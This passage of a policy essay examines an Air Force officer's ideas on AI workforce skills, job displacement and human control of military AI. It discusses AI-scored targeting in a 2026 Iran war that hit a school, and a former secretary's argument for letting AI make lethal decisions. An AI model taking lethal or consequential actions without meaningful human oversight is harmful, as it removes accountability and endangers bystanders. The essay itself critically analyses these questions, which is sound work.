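| Language aptitude | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Numeracy | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning with unfamiliar patterns | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

When Prat and colleagues combined the predictors in statistical models, language aptitude explained an average of 17 percent of the differences between learners, and numeracy only 2 percent. Language aptitude explained 43 percent of the differences in speed, 9 percent in the quality of the program and none in the multiple-choice test. Numeracy predicted almost as well as language aptitude when considered alone, so its low figure means that it added little to what the other tests already predicted. The study had only 36 participants, which is very few for models with this many predictors.

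Later work has been less encouraging. *Toward Finding and Supporting Struggling Students in a Programming Course* (2024) found a weaker link between language tests and programming exam results, though its language tests measured existing knowledge of a language and were too easy for most students. In *Tapping into the Natural Language System with Artificial Languages when Learning Programming* (2024), Hartmann and Bergum had students learn an invented language before learning to program and found no significant benefit.

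Still, an aptitude test for programming would have been worth trying. As many as half of students in introductory programming courses worldwide drop out, according to *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations*. Even a moderately accurate test could therefore save the Air Force many training places that would otherwise go to people who drop out. The DLAB alone would be a poor choice, because a reasoning test predicted every outcome better.

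A proficiency test modeled on the DLPT raises a different problem. Someone fluent in Pashto can usually do the job the Air Force wants from a Pashto speaker, but someone who knows every rule of Python may still write programs nobody can use, because most of the difficulty is in deciding what the program should do and finding out where it fails. The hands-on challenges in section 241 are a reasonable way to address this.

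### An invented example from 2019 and 2026

War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, argued for uniformed software developers partly by pointing to leaders who spend hours each week updating reports by hand. Suppose a mechanic at a bomber base spends two hours every Friday copying tail numbers, faults and part orders from two databases into a spreadsheet that shows which aircraft can fly.

In 2019 she studies Python in the evenings for three months and writes a script that builds the report in ten seconds. Under Kanaan's proposal, the Air Force would have known she had the aptitude, recorded her new skill and perhaps paid her for it.

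In 2026 she describes the report to a commercial model on GenAI.mil, pastes in the column headings and has a script the same afternoon. The first report lists 14 aircraft as ready to fly. She knows only 12 are, because that morning she saw the other two with their engines out. One database writes tail numbers with a hyphen and the other doesn't, so the script failed to match those two aircraft to their faults. The model fixes this in seconds once she explains it, but a clerk who had never worked on the aircraft might have sent the report as it was.

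Finding and training coders took a lot of effort before this change. Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers, used an aptitude test to choose five airmen and one civilian for a three-month coding course. Green reported in *Striker Airmen Coder program sees software built by maintainers to save time* that airmen from the command's maintenance units then built Mercury, a program for scheduling fleet maintenance. One B-52 maintainer on the course had never written code before.

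Knowing something about computing still seems to help when AI writes the program. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) asked 100 students to build small web applications by describing them to a model, without ever seeing the code. Success correlated with computer science test scores at 0.39 and with writing skill at 0.29. These correlations are modest, and expertise might matter more for larger or more sensitive software, but the result suggests that success depends on more than clear writing.

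The case for paying people to know a specific programming language has weakened considerably since 2019, but the case for recording who can build working tools has not. Section 241's test of skill with machine learning tools has held up better than its pay clause, which requires a list of programming languages. Kanaan partly expected this, telling Accenture Federal Services that programming was becoming "less constrained" and less prescriptive. He concluded that philosophers and science fiction writers would matter more.

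### AI literacy for the other 99 percent

Most airmen will never write software, even with a model's help. Kanaan denied in the podcast that "every airman should be a hacker" and said they all needed "technological appreciation". This is close to what others call AI literacy, which means knowing enough about AI's abilities and failures to use it, question it or make decisions about it. For example, a squadron commander who doesn't know Python might still ask which aircraft a corrosion detector was trained on, and how often it misses a bad patch, before she uses it to change her inspection schedule.

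Kanaan was not always consistent about whether every airman should code. Breese's article describes Kanaan's vision as an entire force of airmen who can code solutions to their own problems, but his talk of the 99 percent fits better with literacy for all and coding for those who want it. General John Raymond, then head of the Space Force, did want everyone in his service to speak computer language as a second language, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

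He thought the country needed something similar. In the June 2019 speech that C4ISRNET covered, he called for "another national defense education act". Congress passed the original act in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The act funded student loans, graduate fellowships, and the teaching of science, mathematics and modern foreign languages in schools. Kanaan used it as an example of a country deciding to value engineering, but its funding for languages suits his argument even better, since Congress was already treating both subjects as matters of defence.

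His figures are less reliable. He said that 50,000 graduates a year qualified for 500,000 technology jobs, but C4ISRNET's report gives no source for either number. Taken literally, the figures imply that 450,000 jobs would go unfilled every year, or 4.5 million after a decade, which is hard to believe. Many openings appear because someone has moved between technology jobs. People with other degrees, or none, also fill many openings, and the Air Force's own coding courses depended on that. There may well have been a shortage, but these numbers don't show how large it was.

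Kanaan gained more direct influence over education when he moved to the AI Accelerator. He told AI Magazine that it had three lines of work: research projects, a public discussion of ethics and safety, and AI education for "all demographics, all ages and all ranks". Its education team followed a Pentagon strategy that sorts people into six groups by their role in leading, developing or using AI. A new course for leaders, Lead AI, drew over 1,400 applicants for 200 places, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF-MIT AI Accelerator tackles challenge of cultivating, growing world-class AI workforce*. The course admitted commanders, senior sergeants and senior civilians, some from other services.

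The course drew seven applicants for every place, which is good evidence that leaders wanted to learn about AI. The article appeared in the month the course began, too early to show whether they led differently afterwards. Digital University gave everyone else in the force free access to more than 12,000 online courses, ExecutiveGov reported, although a mechanic on a twelve-hour shift still has to find time to take them.

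### Volunteers or professional engineers

Sweeney, an Air Force officer, wrote his June 2025 brief at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. He agrees with Kanaan that people matter more than technology, but he would start with specialists, and wants the Air Force to create a career field for the engineers it places in units. He imagines an engineer who joins a fighter squadron and begins with its schedules and briefing slides. As she learns the mission, she moves on to fuel planning, where a program could improve on the rules of thumb that a busy crew may rely on.

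Kanaan's approach tends to create a maintenance problem. A mechanic who automates her Friday report has another job, and her commander may reasonably want her back on the flight line. When she moves to a new base, her script stays behind and will break the next time someone renames a column. An engineer has the time to maintain the script and can hand it to a successor. But there will never be an engineer for every report, and engineers can only fix problems they are told about, so the unit needs some AI literacy too.

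Keeping the engineers could be difficult. Sweeney notes that the Air Force was short of 1,142 fighter pilots in 2024, after decades of trying to retain them, and he recommends salaries and bonuses to keep AI talent. Kanaan makes a similar case for paying programmers.

Sweeney's other main proposal is a general who would lead AI adoption for six to ten years and be "trilingual" in technology, operations and acquisition. He cites precedents such as Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear reactor programme for 33 years. Nearly all his examples are successes, so they don't show how often a long-serving leader has held a service back. But short tenures cause problems too. An official Sweeney quotes said that it took a year to learn a senior job and that by eighteen months the holder was a lame duck. Kanaan left for the AI Accelerator about a year after the Air Force set up its AI team,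 when the service had not yet decided what a programming test should measure.

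## Pentagon culture, trust in AI and the fear of being replaced

Sweeney's proposed general would have the rank to give orders, but Kanaan was a captain, the third-lowest of the Air Force's ten officer grades, when he co-chaired its AI team, so he had to persuade people far above him. He reportedly had direct access to General Stephen Wilson, the vice chief of staff, who was the service's second most senior officer. Wilson probably needed little persuading. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lock It Down Back There, R-2*, he predicted that every airman would have something like Amazon's Alexa, or even the Star Wars robot R2-D2, to sift through data and help with decisions.

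### Age and experience

Kanaan said on The Convergence that "experience is not dictated by age any longer," meaning that nobody could claim to know about AI just because they had done a job for a long time. In the same episode he said that the team had written the Air Force's strategy as principles because it wanted to give people an environment to work in rather than tell them how to reach the goal. He also promoted Spark Tank, an annual contest in which airmen pitch ideas, much as entrepreneurs do on the television show Shark Tank.

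Kanaan liked to point out how young the force was. He told Accenture Federal Services that 88 percent of the Air Force were millennials, whom he equated with adults under 40 and called "digital natives". But by the usual definition, the youngest millennials were about 23 in 2019, so most new recruits belonged to the next generation. He gave no source for the figure. It is plausible for active-duty troops, since most join young and can retire on a pension after 20 years. It is less plausible for the workforce as he defined it in the same interview, which included civilians and contractors.

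Even if the figure is right, youth is poor evidence of skill with AI. Someone who grew up with a smartphone has used many programs but may not know how a model learns from examples or why it fails. Only about 2,700 airmen had told the Air Force that they knew a computer language. *Data Literacy for All*, from the Air Force's own Air University, argues that airmen cannot become fluent in AI until they have a solid grounding in data, which suggests that digital natives do not necessarily have one.

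Age mattered less in Kanaan's practical advice than in his slogans. He wanted to combine "the techniques of the old with the ideas of the new", and he told organisations to start with their subject matter experts. An analyst with fifteen years' experience of drone video is more likely than a recruit to notice when software mistakes a water tank for a truck.

### Relief from routine work

When the hosts of the Accenture podcast asked Kanaan for the biggest misperception about AI, he answered, "We are not replacing people." An airman had recently told him about trying to feel relevant "in a world where you're replaceable", and Kanaan did not want anyone to feel that way. He proposed that organisations automate the parts of their best people's work that those people didn't need to do. Costs would then fall "in due time, naturally", he said, but starting with cost cuts or replacing people would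 encourage "perverse behaviors".

He did not say which behaviours, but they are easy to imagine. Suppose a commander tells ten imagery analysts that new software must let her cut four posts within a year. The analysts know which pictures the model gets wrong, and their corrections would improve it, but they have a reason to keep quiet because each correction makes their own jobs easier to cut. The commander might also be tempted to declare the software a success before it works. If she had promised to keep all ten analysts and measured how much more video they could cover, they would have wanted the software to improve.

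This is a good argument about how to introduce AI, but it doesn't settle what happens to the jobs later. Shanahan estimated that perhaps two hours of an analyst's 10-to-12-hour day really mattered. If software took over eight hours of a ten-hour shift, the same team could cover five times as much video, or a fifth of the team could cover the same amount. There was plenty more drone video to watch. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his forces often left information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. In a pay office, however, working faster doesn't increase the number of airmen to pay, so the hours saved can easily lead to job cuts, whatever the software's sponsor intended.

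Jamieson's 2018 plan for Air Force intelligence already counted on fewer airmen. In his interview with VentureBeat, Kanaan came close to conceding that AI would replace some workers. He praised Barack Obama for suggesting that society might pay stay-at-home fathers and art teachers once people no longer had to do "mundane computer jobs". That may be a better world, but the people who held those jobs would still have lost them. Kanaan's promise seems to have been sincere, but a captain could not bind future budget officers to it.

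Routine work also trains beginners. An analyst who spends a year counting cars learns what ordinary traffic looks like, and later notices when a street is unusually quiet. Kanaan's plan helps current experts, but he didn't explain how their successors would learn.

People also disagree about which tasks a machine should take over. Campbell (2026), in *Airmen criticize Air Force's use of AI in suicide prevention training*, reported that the service had put AI-generated imagery into the course, which it said standardized the training. Some airmen found it "cold and unnatural". On this subject, a human touch may matter more than consistency, even if the office that produces the course sees making pictures as a chore.

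### Who decides in the OODA loop

Kanaan responded to worries about trust by limiting what AI does. He explained the limit with the OODA loop, a model that Air Force officer John Boyd developed from studying air combat. People observe a situation, orient themselves by working out what it means, decide what to do and act, then start again by observing the result. In Boyd's theory, the side that completes the steps faster can leave its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed.

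A drone's camera observes a road, and an analyst orients by recognising a convoy and comparing it with last week's traffic. A commander then decides whether to keep watching, and the crew acts. Kanaan told OODA Loop that AI works best at observing and orienting, and that deciding and acting should always be a human job. He told Accenture that AI would reveal patterns people had missed, and people would then ask whether those patterns were reasonable.

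He also thought critics talked as if AI had removed the existing rules. He reminded VentureBeat that the law of armed conflict still applied, and spoke of "public law on meaningful human oversight". However, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is a department policy rather than a law, and a defense secretary can rewrite it without Congress. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported on an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would set legal limits on AI's role in lethal force.

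His division between orienting and deciding is hard to maintain in target identification. Suppose software scores 10,000 buildings and an officer has time to examine only the 50 highest-scoring ones. She rejects 20 and approves the rest. She decides on each of the 50, but the software has already ruled out the other 9,950, which she never sees. It may also have selected the evidence she used to judge the 50. If a record behind one of the scores is wrong, reading the same record carefully won't help her catch the error.

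The 2026 war with Iran made this a practical matter. AI systems that grew out of Project Maven helped to identify and prioritize thousands of targets, according to *Project Maven* (2026), an event page from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, Task & Purpose reported. That is about one every three minutes. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a particular target, since many people work at once and may have prepared much of the list in advance. But the faster a campaign moves, the harder it is to find time to check a target again.

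One strike hit a school. In a Guardian article quoted by Small Wars Journal, Baker blamed old information in Maven's data, because the building had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016 at the latest. "People failed to update a database," Baker wrote, and others had built a system fast enough to make the failure lethal. If Baker's explanation is right, the error came in observing and orienting, the two steps Kanaan considered most suitable for AI, and the human decision afterwards did not catch it. Analysts without any software could have made the same mistake from the same record, so the case also supports Kanaan's argument that data needs constant care.

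Retired Air Force Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction was between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it. The kill chain is the process of finding and striking a target. Kanaan draws a similar distinction, but a person can formally keep control while having little chance to disagree with the software. A better test might be how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations and whether they check them against other sources.

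### The case for delegation

The OODA Loop interviewer agreed with Kanaan, except in cases where people have decided in advance that a machine may act. An officer might switch on a defence against incoming drones for an hour, within a set area, without approving each shot. She has still made a decision, but earlier and for a whole class of events.

Speed is the main reason to let weapons fire without a person approving each shot. At an Air Force conference panel covered in *It's not science fiction* (Barrett, 2026), Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, described threats that leave seconds to respond. He wants people in the loop at first, but eventually wants them to start the loop and then step outside it. His company would benefit, but he is right that someone who needs a minute to approve each shot can't stop a swarm that arrives in ten seconds. The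 risk is not new, and retired Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak gave Task & Purpose the example of a landmine, which can't tell friend from foe and is hard to recall once laid.

Frank Kendall, secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, would delegate much more to AI. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said in 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He thought people could supervise but would lose if they tried to intervene, which would leave them mostly watching.

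By July 2026 he had extended the argument to killing. Once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, he said in Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), "let the AI do it". He said the service first has to be confident in the system, test that it follows specific rules, and give its operators a lot of practice. The machine must also start out better than a person at their best. He pointed out that machines don't get tired or frightened, and that fear can make armed people dangerous.

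Kendall's evidence came from a flight in an F-16 that AI was controlling against an experienced pilot. Whenever the aircraft descended to a safety floor of 10,000 feet, the AI climbed and carried on. He judged that, at this task at least, it was already as good as the Air Force's best pilots. He also thought AI would be perfect on a rifle range where soldiers must decide whether to shoot at pop-up targets.

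Both tasks have clear scores. The range staff know which targets are hostile, and everyone can see whether an aircraft has gone below the floor. In a town, investigators may argue for months about whether a dead man was a fighter, so it's much harder to show that a machine decides better than a person. Some people would object even if it did. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke ask whether a nonhuman should make a lethal decision at all, and measuring accuracy can't settle that question. Kendall's argument is strongest for defences against missiles and drones, where delay is deadly and few bystanders are at risk.

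### Open debate and a government's right to AI

Kanaan wanted the public to hear these arguments. He described the fifth principle of the Air Force's strategy as an open conversation about the ethical, moral and legal uses of AI, and he was pleased that the team had published the strategy unclassified. GovLoop reported that he told an audience people were "talking past each other". He said AI was a tool like a hammer, which can drive nails, pull them out or hurt people. He used the phrase "friction makes traction" to sum up his taste for argument on the Accenture podcast.

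On the same podcast, Kanaan said it was "patently absurd" to think that a representative government should not be trusted with AI, because companies owe a duty to their shareholders while the Air Force owes one to every citizen. He told VentureBeat that democracies make mistakes too, but at least aim to fix them and have to answer to the public. His argument has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not a technology company's board.

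Kanaan's argument relies on voters finding out what the government has done. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses how much about AI in the Iran war remains hidden, including which military decisions the armed forces are automating and how well the systems perform. Some secrecy is unavoidable during a war, but Kanaan's reason for trusting the government weakens as the public knows less.

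It also doesn't follow that a supplier must accept every use. The Pentagon was running Claude on its classified network, so Anthropic had not denied the government AI. The company refused two uses, one of which WBUR (2026) described as weapons that need no human oversight to launch attacks. That refusal is very close to Kanaan's own rule that people should decide and act. He told VentureBeat that everyone from developer to customer had some responsibility to "sometimes say 'no'", though he was talking about China's surveillance of the Uyghurs. He could reply that China's government is not representative. But an elected government can also ask for something wrong, so a developer who takes that responsibility seriously has to judge the request as well as the government making it.

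### Whether airmen will trust AI agents

Since then, the Air Force has asked its people for more than the "technological appreciation" Kanaan wanted. Its April 2025 doctrine note, part of its official guidance on how it fights, requires personnel to be "AI fluent". Air University explains this as being able to comprehend, interpret and navigate AI systems.

Fluency may not be enough for agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) reported in September that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions. An airman can read a chatbot's answer and ignore it, but an agent may have already sent a message or changed a schedule by the time the airman sees what it did.

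Kanaan told OODA Loop that people would have to build trust in AI as they do with one another, which takes time. This is sensible advice for a new system, whose users can start it on small jobs, check the results and gradually add harder ones. But while a colleague remains the same person, a supplier can replace a model overnight, and the old model's record doesn't show that the new one is reliable. A system that is reliable in one place may also be less reliable in another. Kanaan acknowledged to VentureBeat that a vision algorithm from one city would not perform well somewhere completely different without retraining.

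*Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports Kendall's view that simulations and exercises will be key to trust between operators and collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), which are semi-autonomous drones. Crews can encounter more failures in a few weeks of simulation than in years of flying, and the useful lesson is often when to distrust the aircraft.

Permissions could serve a similar purpose on the ground. An agent in a maintenance squadron might read fault reports and order spare parts. Ordering a part is an action, so Kanaan's rule, taken literally, would require a person to approve every $20 filter. A squadron could reasonably let the agent order cheap, returnable parts and require a mechanic's approval for any part that is expensive or affects whether an aircraft is fit to fly.
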